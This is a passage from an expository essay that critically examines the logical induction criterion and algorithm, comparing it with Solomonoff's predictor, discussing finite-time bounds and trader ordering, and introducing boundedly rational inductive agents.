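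Proving that the criterion can be met was also worthwhile, because some attractive proposals in this area turned out to be impossible to compute. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues described a way of assigning probabilities to logical statements that had several of the properties people wanted, but Sawin and Demski proved that no program can even approximate it. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, defends logical induction as an existence proof that a reasoner can have certain long-run properties, and points out that much of theoretical computer science also consists of results about the long run.

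Andrew Critch, one of the theory's inventors, separated the standard from the algorithm in a table when presenting the work of Garrabrant and colleagues. For each of three theories, the table lists in separate columns the kind of agent it describes, the arguments for it, and the evidence that it is feasible. LIA appears only in the feasibility column, alongside Solomonoff induction for probability theory and AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose actions, for the theory of rational choice. LIA is in one respect the most practical of the three, because the other two are not computable.

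### The comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff's predictor, published in 1964, forecasts a sequence of bits. It treats every program that might be producing the sequence as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight, so a 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. Programs that get a bit wrong drop out. No computer can do this exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has paused will ever print another bit. Even so, the predictor does as well as any computable one, apart from a limited amount of extra error.

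Garrabrant and colleagues say that Solomonoff's theory is the right comparison for logical induction. They argue that the theory has been useful because its basic recipe (consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalise complexity) is now common in statistics and machine learning. This somewhat supports the idea that impractical theories can be fruitful, although the practical methods could share the recipe without having come from the theory.

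They hope that logical induction will supply a similar recipe for mathematics, with experts that can be much smaller. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the whole sequence, but a trader can correct just one kind of mistake. For example, when φ and "not not φ" have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the other without using the meaning of φ. The market combines the corrections from all the traders.

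Solomonoff, however, was describing an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, so the fact that real computers can't reach it is no objection. The same goes for the rule against accepting a sure loss, if it is read as a rule for people who can see every consequence of their beliefs. Savage complained that this rule is no use to someone whose thinking takes time and effort. These precedents therefore show that an unreachable standard can be useful, but not that it can be a standard for limited reasoners.

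The limiting prices of a logical inductor strictly dominate Solomonoff's predictor. The limiting price of the statement that an unknown sequence begins with a given string of bits is always at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives. The reverse is not true, because a logical inductor gives positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, to which Solomonoff's method gives probability zero.

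### A standard that no efficient reasoner can meet

No reasoner that runs in polynomial time can satisfy the logical induction criterion. Suppose someone's reasoning takes n³ steps on day n. If a trader that takes n¹⁰ steps can make unlimited money from their beliefs, those beliefs fail the criterion, even though the reasoner had no time to find the mistakes.

If a norm can only require what a reasoner can do, the criterion is not a norm for polynomial-time reasoners. It still seems like real progress, because it replaces logical omniscience, a standard that no program can meet, with one that some slow programs can. But it doesn't cover the reasoners that "bounded rationality" usually refers to.

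A reasoner either satisfies the criterion or doesn't, and the criterion includes no measure of how close a reasoner comes. This is a problem for a defender who replies that coming close is enough. Copying a logical inductor's beliefs isn't sufficient, since a market that publishes LIA's prices late copies them exactly and is still easy to exploit.

Kosoy answers the problem of slowness with an analogy to machine learning. Statistical learning theory proves that, under certain conditions, one can learn by choosing whichever hypothesis makes the fewest errors on the training data. For neural networks, finding this hypothesis is *NP-hard*, so nobody knows a fast method that always succeeds, and most experts think there isn't one. Engineers use gradient descent instead, and it works well in practice. Kosoy expects that logical induction also has efficient counterparts for some large and natural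 class of problems.

This could well be right, but the two cases differ. NP-hardness is about worst cases, so gradient descent can still find the best hypothesis on the particular problem an engineer cares about. A polynomial-time market can't succeed in the same way, because the criterion covers all efficient traders at once and some of them will always exploit the market. Any efficient counterpart of a logical inductor therefore has to meet a weaker criterion.

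### Restricting the traders to linear time

The obvious way to weaken the criterion is to consider fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework would work just as well with traders that run in linear time.

This change removes one of the main reasons for LIA's slowness. One can list the linear-time traders so that trader k may take at most k × n steps on day n, with each program reappearing under ever higher limits. The first 1,000 traders then take at most about 500 million steps in total on day 1,000, and the first n traders never take more than n³ steps on day n. The lower bound on running time also doesn't apply to a market that only has to resist these traders.

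Using only fast traders doesn't produce a fast market, because Budgeter and MarketMaker can still take exponential time. The 2016 paper does not settle whether some other market could avoid exploitation by all linear-time traders while running in polynomial time.

Some of the theorems would also need new proofs. To show that prices converge, for example, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that buys a share of φ when its price is low and sells it when the price is high. If the price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, the trader would gain about 20 cents on each swing. To track what it already owns, the trader writes an order that refers to the prices on every earlier day. On day n, the order contains about n of these references, each with a day number of up to about log n digits, so writing it takes roughly n log n steps, which is slightly too many for a linear-time trader.

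Another trader ensures that the price of a statement can't tend to zero unless the axioms refute it. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends at most $1 in total, but if the price tends to zero, the number of shares it holds grows without limit. The paper's version takes about n³ log n steps to write its order. Perhaps a cleverer program could do the same in linear time, but someone would have to find it.

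Other results carry over easily. For example, if the market priced some proved statement below 90 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day from a fixed date on, which takes hardly any computing time.

The market would also learn fewer patterns. An ordinary logical inductor has to learn the nth digit of π, but a market that faces only linear-time traders could keep pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents if no linear-time method predicts the digits. This is hardly a defect in a theory of limited reasoners, since most people would not call someone irrational for being unsure of the millionth digit of π after a million days.

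A drawback is that the standard would depend on the type of computer. Polynomial time is nearly the same on all ordinary models of computation, but linear time isn't. A machine with a single tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, because it has to keep moving from one end to the other, while an ordinary computer needs about n. So a trader might count as linear-time on one machine and not on another. Choosing a machine would solve this, and a theory of bounded rationality probably has to choose one at some point, but the 2016 criterion avoids the choice.

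### Whose limits the theory describes

The theory limits which theorems the reasoner has received by day n and how long the traders may compute, but not how long the reasoner may compute. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner as a person who uses a computer to fill in one column of a huge spreadsheet each day, and they say that in their algorithm this person has more computing power every day. They usually call such reasoners "deductively limited".

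By day 10, the standard deductive process has released only the theorems with proofs of at most 10 characters, while LIA may already have to check about 10³⁰ truth assignments. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, the same effort would be enough to check every possible proof of up to about 22 characters. Oddly, then, the reasoner is ignorant of these longer proofs because the deductive process releases theorems on a schedule, not because the reasoner lacks the computing power to find them.

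The criterion also doesn't require the reasoner to make good use of its own computing power. For example, the question on day n might be whether digit number 2ⁿ of π is a 7. On day 40, that is roughly the trillionth digit. No known method computes these digits in time polynomial in n. If no efficient trader can predict them better than chance, a logical inductor will assign a probability of about 10% to a 7, even if its own algorithm runs for far more steps each day than computing the digit would take.

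A logical inductor's uncertainty reflects the limits of its critics, the traders, more than its own. This makes some sense as a model of a scientific community, whose individual members can each do less than the whole, but much less as a model of one person with an hour to decide what to believe. Critch seems to have been aware of the gap. He writes in his slides that theoretical models of "limited (and eventually, bounded) reasoners" could help economics and game theory, which suggests that boundedness was still to come. But on a later slide he writes that researchers can already use the theory to analyse bounded reasoners better.

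### Logical inductors as models of reasoners

Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors can already serve as a "drop-in replacement" for logically omniscient reasoners in game theory, economics and theoretical models of AI. Critch lists Nash equilibria, auctions and the value of information among the candidates.

Chess illustrates what such a replacement could do. The rules determine what happens if both sides play perfectly, so logically omniscient players would know the result before the first move. Real players don't know it, and neither would two logical inductors that had only had time to learn from simpler positions. An omniscient player would also gain nothing from an hour of analysis, but a logical inductor's prices change as it thinks, so a theorist can at least ask what those changes are worth.

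For this purpose the algorithm's running time may not matter much. Economists who assume omniscient consumers only need to know what such a consumer would believe, and never have to simulate one. The theorems about logical inductors similarly describe what a reasoner would believe, but under a weaker assumption than omniscience.

Some of these theorems do describe beliefs that a sensible limited reasoner would have. A logical inductor learns to believe many statements long before it has a proof, and it learns how statements constrain each other. Suppose an efficient program lists groups of seven statements, with exactly three true in each group, but it is hard to tell which three. The prices in each group eventually add up to about $3, even while new evidence moves the individual prices up and down.

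Logical inductors also have reasonable beliefs about programs that never stop. If the axioms are too weak to prove that a program runs forever, a logical inductor never becomes certain that it does. But it learns not to expect the program to stop within a million steps, or within any other number of steps computable from n.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later judgement. Suppose it now prices a conjecture at 20 cents. Once it has learned how its own beliefs work, its current price on the assumption that it will price the conjecture above 95 cents next year is about 95 cents or more. It makes an exception for paradoxes. If a sentence is true exactly when next year's price for it is below 50 cents, then its current price on the assumption that next year's price is 50 cents or more is close to zero. People rely on the same kind of trust when they plan to "sleep on" a question,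 but omniscient reasoners never need it for mathematical questions.

In game theory, though, a player choosing among three actions has to consider what would happen if it took each of them, including the two it won't take. If the player is a deterministic program, "the program takes action B" may be refutable, in which case its limiting price is zero. Garrabrant and colleagues admit they can't guarantee that a logical inductor's beliefs conditional on such a statement are reasonable. They think the beliefs are probably sensible until the statement is refuted, much as mathematicians before 1994 could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A model of strategic choice needs firmer assurance than that, so "drop-in" is an overstatement for game theory.

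Logical induction is weakest as a description of where ideas come from. Astronomers had long known that Newton's theory got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Einstein's general relativity got it right, so the old observations strongly supported it. The hard part was thinking of general relativity in the first place. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "invent" their theories "by sheer brute force", by going through all polynomial-time methods of finding patterns.

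LIA doesn't treat old evidence as Einstein's contemporaries did, either. Suppose trader number 500 uses a rule that would have made the right trade on each of the previous 499 days. LIA gives it the same starting weight as if the rule would have been wrong every time, because the weight depends only on the trader's budget and its place on the list. The trader has to earn its influence from day 500 onwards. A logical inductor does learn from old data in a weaker sense, since later traders can base new bets on patterns in it. But none of this explains how a scientist with limited time comes up with a good idea before trying all the bad ones.

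### Perfect prices that fail the criterion

If the criterion is the main contribution, it needs to be the right one. One reason for doubt is that the limiting prices of a logical inductor do not satisfy it. These prices are coherent and value every theorem at $1, so one might expect them to be the best prices.

A simple trader exploits them. On day n, it writes down a false equation more than n characters long, such as 1 + 1 + … + 1 = 1, and buys n shares. The equation is refutable, so its limiting price is zero and the shares are free. With the standard deductive process, every theorem released by day n has at most n characters, so none contains this equation, and the equation is true in some plausible world. On day 1,000 the trader therefore has shares that might be worth $1,000, and it has paid nothing. This counts as exploitation because the trader's possible losses are zero and its possible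 gains grow without limit.

An actual logical inductor avoids this by charging a little for the shares. For example, if the price of the day's equation were 1/n dollars, the trader would spend $1 every day on statements that the deductive process later refutes, and its losses would have no limit. The price can still tend to zero if it falls slowly enough.

The limiting prices fail the criterion because they are certain too early. Exploitation counts profits in any plausible world, so the criterion penalises a reasoner for premature certainty, even when the reasoner is right. The limiting prices also aren't computable, so strictly speaking they don't form a market in the paper's sense, but that is a separate problem.

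A reader called this result troubling in a discussion with Abram Demski. The 2016 paper builds on Demski's earlier work on probabilities for logical statements. Demski found the result puzzling but far from damning. He guessed that the worry came from a feeling that a reasoner's updates should lead towards maximal knowledge, and pointed out that logical inductors fit this feeling in another way, by trusting their later opinions more than their present ones.

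He also described unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. Weakening the criterion seems to create a problem. Suppose a deductive process reports one coin toss a day and every toss comes up heads. A market that always prices heads at $1 and tails at zero is never wrong, but it hasn't learned anything, because its designer built in the answer. The original criterion rules this market out, since a trader can collect free shares in tomorrow's toss landing tails. A criterion that allows constant prices would presumably allow this market.

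Demski's solution is to require a method that works for *every* deductive process. The all-heads market fails this test as soon as a process reports tails. As he remembered the theorem, the weaker criterion and the original one are equivalent when a method must meet them for every deductive process. He thought the 2016 paper should have focused on this universal version, because logical induction is interesting only if it works when the process isn't known in advance. LIA passes the test because its construction accepts any deductive process as input.

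If the theorem is right, it answers the worry fairly well. The limiting prices for Peano arithmetic would count as another case of built-in answers, and the choice between the two criteria would make no difference to general methods of learning. But Demski recalled the result from memory, said that it might need further technical assumptions, and still hadn't written it up when a reader later asked about it. Critch's table also suggests that the criterion wasn't final. Its column for a minimal set of conditions that define a good reasoner lists the axioms for probability theory but only three question marks for logical uncertainty.

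### Does a subjective Bayesian need a criterion?

A more radical objection is that there was no problem to solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended the paper in his blog post *Stuff That's Happened* (2016), and the physicist Matt Leifer replied in the comments that logical omniscience is a pseudo-problem for *subjective Bayesians*, who treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief.

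Unlike most people, Leifer takes the Dutch book argument to mean that a rational person must refuse a bet that they *believe* is certain to lose. If they don't know that it will lose, accepting it isn't irrational. A mathematician could therefore bet on the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time, without breaking any rule. Leifer accepts that this weakens probability theory. For example, the probability that the next car is "red or green" is the sum of the two separate probabilities only for someone who believes that a car can't be both, and seeing a red car with green racing stripes might change that belief.

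He also denied that rational people have to learn from experience in any particular way. A subjective Bayesian can identify beliefs that make induction reasonable for the person who has them, but nobody is obliged to have those beliefs. On his view, logical induction just describes one such set of beliefs about mathematics.

Benson-Tilsen answered Leifer in the same thread on Aaronson's blog. He agreed that people can have degrees of belief about facts that logic already determines, but he thought Leifer's rule, which resembles Hacking's, was too weak. Under such a rule, people can be criticised only for conflicts with what they already know, so they have no incentive to find out anything new. Eells had already pointed this out about Hacking's proposal.

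Suppose someone buys shares in one remote digit of π after another, paying 99 cents for a share worth $1 if the digit is a 7, and about a tenth of the digits are 7s. Anyone who sells them a share each time gains 89 cents on average, or about $890 over a thousand digits. The buyer never believes that any particular bet is certain to lose, and on Leifer's view they need not conclude anything from the previous thousand, so they can go on losing forever without being irrational. These prices violate the logical induction criterion because an efficient trader can exploit them.

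Leifer could accept this consequence, and a strict subjectivist probably would. Benson-Tilsen argued that mathematics is a poor place to be so permissive, because whether a statement is provable doesn't depend on anyone's assumptions, so a reasoner can be judged against an objective record. With ordinary evidence, people may start from different assumptions, and there may be no neutral way to choose between them. Leifer had also suggested attaching probabilities to sentences of ordinary language, whose logical structure is always open to revision. Benson-Tilsen replied that this doesn't help with long computations, because someone can describe a computation exactly and still not know its result.

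His reply is a good argument for having some standard that penalises repeated, avoidable losses, but a weaker one for this particular standard, because a much less demanding criterion would also rule out repeatedly paying 99 cents for a one-in-ten chance. For example, a market that only had to resist linear-time traders could not keep making this mistake if the deductive process settled each digit promptly. Benson-Tilsen himself called logical induction a "candidate criterion" and said that researchers were still trying to understand it in a more philosophically satisfying way.

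## What the criterion guarantees by any given day

The logical induction criterion forbids unlimited profit over infinitely many days, but on its own it implies nothing about the prices on day 100 or day 1,000,000. People who have to act on their beliefs need a *finite-time guarantee*, meaning a bound on error or loss that holds by a stated day. LIA has a very weak one, which comes from the algorithm rather than the criterion.

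### Ruining finitely many days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. For example, if every price in a logical inductor is set to zero on day 23, the market gives "1 + 1 = 2" no chance of being true that day, but it is still a logical inductor.

The mispricing can last much longer than a day. Suppose a market priced φ and "not φ" at 30 cents each for its first million days and priced everything perfectly afterwards. The trader that buys both at a profit of 16 cents a day would gain $160,000 in total, which the criterion allows.

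The proof must also handle traders that keep using old prices. Suppose a trader exploits the damaged market, and the number of shares it buys each day depends on the price of φ on day 23. That price would be different in the undamaged market, so the trader might trade differently forever. The proof therefore rewrites the trader's program, replacing every reference to a price from the damaged days with that price's value in the damaged market. The rewritten trader makes the same trades as the original on all later days, so its total differs from the original's by at most a fixed amount, and it exploits the undamaged market.

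This argument works for any finite number of days, so a logical inductor can have absurd beliefs for longer than anyone will ever run it. On day 17 it might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent. The usual formula for the probability of φ given ψ divides the first price by the second, which gives 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues give this example and cap such probabilities at 100%. They also accept that a logical inductor may occasionally be certain of something false, such as that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, although it always corrects such errors eventually.

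This freedom is mathematically convenient. When "Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor's conditional probabilities also form a logical inductor, it first resets a finite number of awkward prices. Computer scientists ignore finitely many cases too. A program that takes a century on each of its first thousand inputs can still run in polynomial time, but nobody would call it fast without looking at those inputs. The early days matter in the same way for a limited reasoner, because it only gets finitely many days.

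### Why nobody can compute a deadline

Even for an undamaged market, there is no general way to calculate how long to wait for good prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every logical inductor over a theory that represents computable functions.

Suppose a program could compute deadlines for theorems. Given a statement φ, it might calculate that if φ is a theorem, its price will stay above 90 cents after day 1,000, above 99 cents after day 50,000, and so on for every smaller tolerance. One could then find out whether φ is provable by running two searches at the same time:

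1. Look through all possible proofs for a proof of φ.
2. Look through the market's prices for a missed deadline, such as a price of 85 cents on day 1,200.

If φ is a theorem, the first search finds a proof and the second never finds anything. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1. If that limit is 99.7 cents, for example, the price will be below 99.9 cents on some day after the deadline for staying above it, and the second search succeeds. So one of the two searches always finishes with the right answer. But no program can decide which statements Peano arithmetic proves, so no program can compute these deadlines.

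Provability induction has the same limitation. It applies to a list that repeats a single theorem every day, because such a list is easy to produce. If a program could compute, for any such list, a day after which the prices stay above 90 cents, above 99 cents and so on, it would provide the deadlines that cannot exist. A logical inductor eventually learns the pattern, but no program can therefore compute in general when it will do so.

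A reasoner that simply waits for proofs has no computable deadline either. Suppose it prices every statement at zero until someone proves it and at $1 from then on. A computable deadline for this reasoner would be a computable limit on how long one must search for a proof, and no such limit exists. Logical inductors are supposed to improve on such reasoners, but in this respect they don't.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between a logical inductor's running time and how quickly its prices approach their limits, and they leave measuring that trade-off as an open problem. More computing power might well help with particular statements, but no amount would give a computable deadline for all theorems.

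### Does it matter that the criterion has no rates?

An online critic of the theory who goes by Rob thought the definition of exploitation was too weak to be useful. It covers whether a trader can make unlimited profit, but not how quickly the market corrects the mistake the trader is profiting from.

Rob compared two ways of finding the square root of 2. Newton's method starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replaces the guess x with the average of x and 2/x. After four steps the error is less than two trillionths. The other method goes through all fractions in an arbitrary order and keeps the best one found so far. Both methods converge on the right answer, but only the first is useful, so a proof that a method converges doesn't show that it is useful. Rob thought that LIA resembled the second method, because it goes through the traders in an arbitrary order.

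He also proposed a thought experiment. LIA adds trader number k on day k. Suppose someone changed it to stop after trader number 10¹⁰⁰. The prices would be exactly the same for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, so nobody would ever notice. But infinitely many traders would be missing, so nothing would guarantee that the market met the criterion, and the theorems about logical inductors would no longer apply. If LIA's early prices are any good, something other than the criterion must explain why.

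Vanessa Kosoy, who defended the theory, replied that stopping the list of traders does less damage than this suggests. The proof of provability induction uses one trader for each list of theorems and each tolerance. If the trader that buys theorems from some list below 90 cents is among the first 10¹⁰⁰, the shortened LIA still can't keep underpricing those theorems forever. Rob answered that one would have to work out again which results survived, and that only finitely many of the infinitely many original ones would. In Kosoy's example, the result survives because a particular trader is on the list, which is a fact about the algorithm.

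Rob also complained that the theorems hold only for one pattern at a time. For each pattern there is a day by which the market has learned it to a given accuracy, but there may be no day by which it has learned all of them. For example, if the market learned pattern number k on day k², it would have learned a thousand patterns by day 1,000,000 and still have infinitely many left.

Kosoy answered that no learner can avoid this. If two hypotheses about a sequence of bits agree on the first million bits and disagree afterwards, no method can tell them apart before then, and other pairs take even longer to disagree. Bayesian reasoners have the same problem, and how fast they learn depends on the prior probability they gave the right hypothesis.

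Bayesian reasoners do have a limit on the number of mistakes they make. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty and starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Each time the reasoner makes a mistake, by giving the actual next bit a probability of 50% or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of the true hypothesis. This can happen at most ten times, because ten doublings bring the probability to 1. The mistakes might come in the first ten days or a million days apart. Kosoy pointed out that a similar bound holds for markets built like LIA, with a trader's starting weight in place of the hypothesis's starting probability.

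The bound has to depend on the trader, because it would be unreasonable to require a day after which no trader could make more than a small profit. Consider a block of six consecutive digits of π that the market cannot predict. There are a million possibilities, so each is priced at about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Some efficient trader happens to have the right six digits written into its program. Without computing anything, it can turn a dollar into about a million dollars. However late the day, there are digits further along in π and traders that contain them. These profits come from luck and don't show that the market has reasoned badly.

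The same participant argued that doing well against even a single trader can mean a lot, since one efficient trader can check a growing collection of statements and try many proof strategies at once. Rob was not persuaded, because Garrabrant and his co-authors had chosen to define good reasoning by these traders and this kind of exploitation. If the definitions led only to weak results, he saw that as a reason to look for better ones. He thought a faster version of LIA with a well-chosen list of traders might work well, but he didn't expect the criterion to explain why.

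### An objection from computability

Another participant thought that a faster algorithm would not solve the problem. Suppose someone could compute, for any given statement, how many days a logical inductor must run to get within 25 cents of the statement's limiting price. They could then run it for that long and put statements priced above 50 cents in one group and all others in a second. Every theorem would end up in the first group and every refutable statement in the second. Logicians have proved that no program can sort statements in this way. A faster algorithm could therefore shorten each day, but its user would still have no general way to compute how many days are enough.

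This participant compared logical induction to an exponential-time algorithm for a problem that has no polynomial-time solution. Having such an algorithm is no reason to expect a fast one, just as knowing that a logical inductor's prices converge is no reason to expect good prices within a reasonable time.

Other ways of assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements face the same difficulty. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study whether such probabilities can be computable. In one framework, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If only *provable* statements must have probability 1, the probabilities can be definable, but in the most natural version of this weaker framework they still cannot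 be computable. Similarly, a logical inductor's limiting prices can be defined as the limits of a computable sequence, but we cannot compute how close the sequence has come to them.

So the objection is right about the limiting prices, but it doesn't rule out a computable bound on the total cost of a market's mistakes, because such a bound need not determine when the mistakes will happen. LIA has a bound of this kind.

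### How far ahead of LIA a trader can get

The bound follows from how LIA combines its traders. TradingFirm includes a copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars and multiplies that copy's trades by 2^(−k−b). Garrabrant and colleagues prove two facts about TradingFirm that let us calculate how much any copy can win.

MarketMaker limits the firm's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, so the firm's total gain by any given day is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

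Second, a copy with a budget of b dollars never loses more than b dollars in a plausible world. The weighted losses of all the copies together therefore can't exceed

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = $2.

Let G be the gain of one particular copy in some plausible world. Its weighted gain, minus at most $2 for the losses of the others, is no more than the firm's total gain, which is less than $1:

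2^(−k−b) × G − 2 < 1, so G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

The copy of trader 20 with a budget of $1 can therefore never be more than $6,291,456 ahead on any day. This bound strictly covers only the copy, which starts trading on day 20 and has its trades cut if it risks losing more than its budget. But if the trader itself is never down by a whole dollar from day 20 onwards, the copy makes the same trades, so the bound also covers the trader, apart from anything it won or lost in the first 19 days.

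Suppose trader 20 buys φ and "not φ" when they cost less than $1 together, and so gains the square of the shortfall each day. A shortfall of 10 cents or more earns it at least one cent, so after the trader joins, LIA can have a shortfall that large on at most about 629 million days. This is a finite-time guarantee that can be computed in advance.

The bound is also useless in practice. The shortfall is never more than $1, so this trader can't gain more than $1 a day. For the first six million days, the bound would hold even if LIA priced both statements at zero every day. LIA is so slow that no computer will run it long enough for the bound to exclude anything.

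The bound is weaker still if proofs arrive late. Suppose the market prices each day's theorem at 50 cents, and the proof of day n's theorem arrives on day 2ⁿ. A trader starts on day 20 with a dollar, buys two shares, waits for the proof, and then puts all its money into that day's theorem. Each round doubles its money, so it needs 23 rounds to get more than $6,291,456 ahead. The first round ends on day 1,048,576, and the second on a day whose number has more than 300,000 digits. Until the 23rd round ends, the bound on this trader's winnings does not prevent LIA from mispricing every theorem on the list.

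### The order of the traders

The bound doubles with each place on the list. If the trader that buys φ and "not φ" has a budget of $1, its position makes the following difference:

| Position on the list | Limit on the trader's winnings | Limit on days with a shortfall of 10 cents or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $12 | 1,200 |
| 10 | $6,144 | 614,400 |
| 20 | $6,291,456 | about 629 million |
| 100 | about $7.6 × 10³⁰ | about 7.6 × 10³² |

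LIA meets the criterion whatever order it lists the traders in. A market that lists a trillion useless traders first is as much a logical inductor as one that first lists the best traders anyone can think of.

Listing the shortest programs first doesn't work well with LIA's weights. There are over a million programs shorter than 20 bits, so a 20-bit trader would join only after day 1,000,000, and the limit on its winnings would be a number with more than 300,000 digits. Kosoy suggested setting a trader's weight by the length of its program instead, as in Solomonoff's predictor. A 20-bit trader would then have a weight of 2⁻²⁰. If the weights of all traders add up to at most 1, then by the same calculation, its winnings with a budget of $1 are again at most $6,291,456 (3 × 2²¹). The programs would still need time limits, as they do in LIA.

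We can't expect a much better bound than this. If a market can't predict six digits of π, a trader whose program contains them can turn a dollar into about a million. Storing those digits takes about 20 bits, and each further bit can double the trader's winnings, so a general bound has to grow about as fast as 2 to the power of the program's length.

Rob and Kosoy disagreed about whether there is any good reason to prefer one order for LIA's list. Rob contrasted LIA with *structural risk minimisation*, a statistical method for deciding how complicated a model to fit. The method might fit a straight line to some data, then a quadratic, then a cubic, and accept a more complicated curve only if the better fit outweighs a penalty for complexity. Rob argued that the order matters in this method because complexity appears in the formula for the error. With little data, a complicated curve is more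 likely to fit the noise. He saw nothing comparable in LIA's list.

Kosoy replied that any list of hypotheses can be treated the same way, with an error bound that depends on how early a good hypothesis appears. Starting with simple curves works well because most real-world relationships are fairly smooth. Similarly, one could put simple traders first because simple patterns are more likely to matter. This seems reasonable, but the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Kosoy did not know whether versions of LIA based on different languages would have similar prices.

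This is a problem for the defence that the criterion matters and the algorithm does not. The criterion alone guarantees nothing about any particular day. The finite-time bound depends on LIA's weights, which the criterion does not require a market to have. Defenders who claim that a logical inductor's mistakes are limited in advance therefore have to appeal to the algorithm, and then its enormous running time counts against them.

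One solution would be to put the bound into the criterion itself. The new criterion would assign each trader a weight and require that no trader ever get further ahead than its weight and budget allow. LIA would satisfy this for its own weights. A market that priced φ and "not φ" at zero for its first ten million days could still meet the 2016 criterion, but it would fail the new one if the trader that buys both were in position 20. The new criterion would therefore exclude some bad behaviour in a finite period. But someone would have to justify the weights, and polynomial-time markets still couldn't meet the new criterion, because it is stricter than the original.

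### Explicit rates in related work

For simpler betting problems, researchers have proved much tighter bounds. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) analyses a strategy that bets repeatedly on numbers within a fixed range, spreading its money over all possible fixed bets. Its *regret* is how far the logarithm of its money falls behind that of the best fixed bet in hindsight. After n rounds, the regret is at most on the order of ln n, which is about 14 when n is a million. For suitable random data, it is eventually on the order of ln ln n, which is about 2.6 for the same n.

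Kosoy expected to find such cumulative bounds for her own related theory of forecasting. They are harder to get for mathematical statements, because a bet on a number pays out as soon as the number appears, while a bet on a theorem may stay open until the theorem is proved, however long that takes.

In *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) still defines logical induction by the absence of unlimited profit and gives no rate. Levine calls it a precise way for a "computationally bounded agent" to update its confidence while others are still looking for proofs. That is true only if the agent may use more than polynomial time and doesn't need its answers by any particular day.

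In the same part of the survey, Levine does ask for explicit numbers in a related problem. Two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will, but they search only for proofs up to a certain length. Theorists know that the programs cooperate once this length is large enough, and Levine asks how large it has to be. An explicit answer would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". For logical induction, a comparable result would give the number of days a market needs to learn a given pattern when the proofs arrive promptly.

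## Agents that run only slightly slower than the hypotheses they test

LIA has to find prices for many statements at once, and some of the bets on them may stay open for a very long time. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that avoids both difficulties, called a *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA). It makes one decision at a time, sees the result immediately, and gradually learns which programs' advice to follow. It can run almost as fast as those programs.

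### Promises and tests

In each round the agent chooses from a finite list of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which it estimates in advance. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that they would have given any particular reward. The agent aims only for a high reward in the current round.

A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. A chess hypothesis might recommend a knight move and promise a reward of 0.6, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

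A BRIA has to meet two requirements. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. For every positive number ε, the average of its estimates minus its rewards over the first T rounds must eventually stay at or below ε as T grows. An agent could satisfy this by always estimating zero, so the requirement alone doesn't constrain its choices.

The second requirement, *coverage*, deals with hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum, over all its tests, of

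reward − promise.

The agent covers a hypothesis if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds, or if its record, checked in the rounds where it promises more, falls without limit. A BRIA must cover every hypothesis in some chosen set, such as all programs that fit into 8 megabytes or all programs that run within a certain time limit.

The agent can't avoid testing hypotheses by making high estimates, because it would then overestimate its rewards. If it makes low estimates, reliable hypotheses will promise more than it estimates, and testing won't lower their records. So in the long run, the agent's average reward must be at least the average promised by any hypothesis in the set whose promises are always met.

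An agent that drops the promises and follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most in tests can be misled, as an example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows. The options are sums of money, and the rounds alternate between low ones, which offer 0.2 or 0.4, and high ones, which offer 0.6 or 0.9. One hypothesis always takes the larger sum. Another takes 0.4 in low rounds but only 0.6 in high rounds. If the agent happens to test the first only in low rounds and the second only in high rounds, the first earns 0.4 per test and the second earns 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. If hypotheses must also make promises, the first promises 0.4 in low rounds and 0.9 in high rounds, and it earns what it promised in every test. The agent's estimate in high rounds must therefore rise to 0.9, and it has to take the 0.9 almost every time to avoid overestimating.

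### A digit of π or a sure payment

Suppose an agent has to choose between a sure payment of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under ordinary decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and choose the reward if the digit is 1. An agent that can't compute the digit should take the 0.6.

The paper turns this into a sequence of decisions. In round t, the agent chooses between a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and a sure payment that varies from round to round. Suppose the payments alternate between 0.3 and 0.6. Always taking the payment earns an average of 0.45 per round, always taking the digit earns about 0.5, and taking the digit only when the payment is 0.3 earns about 0.55.

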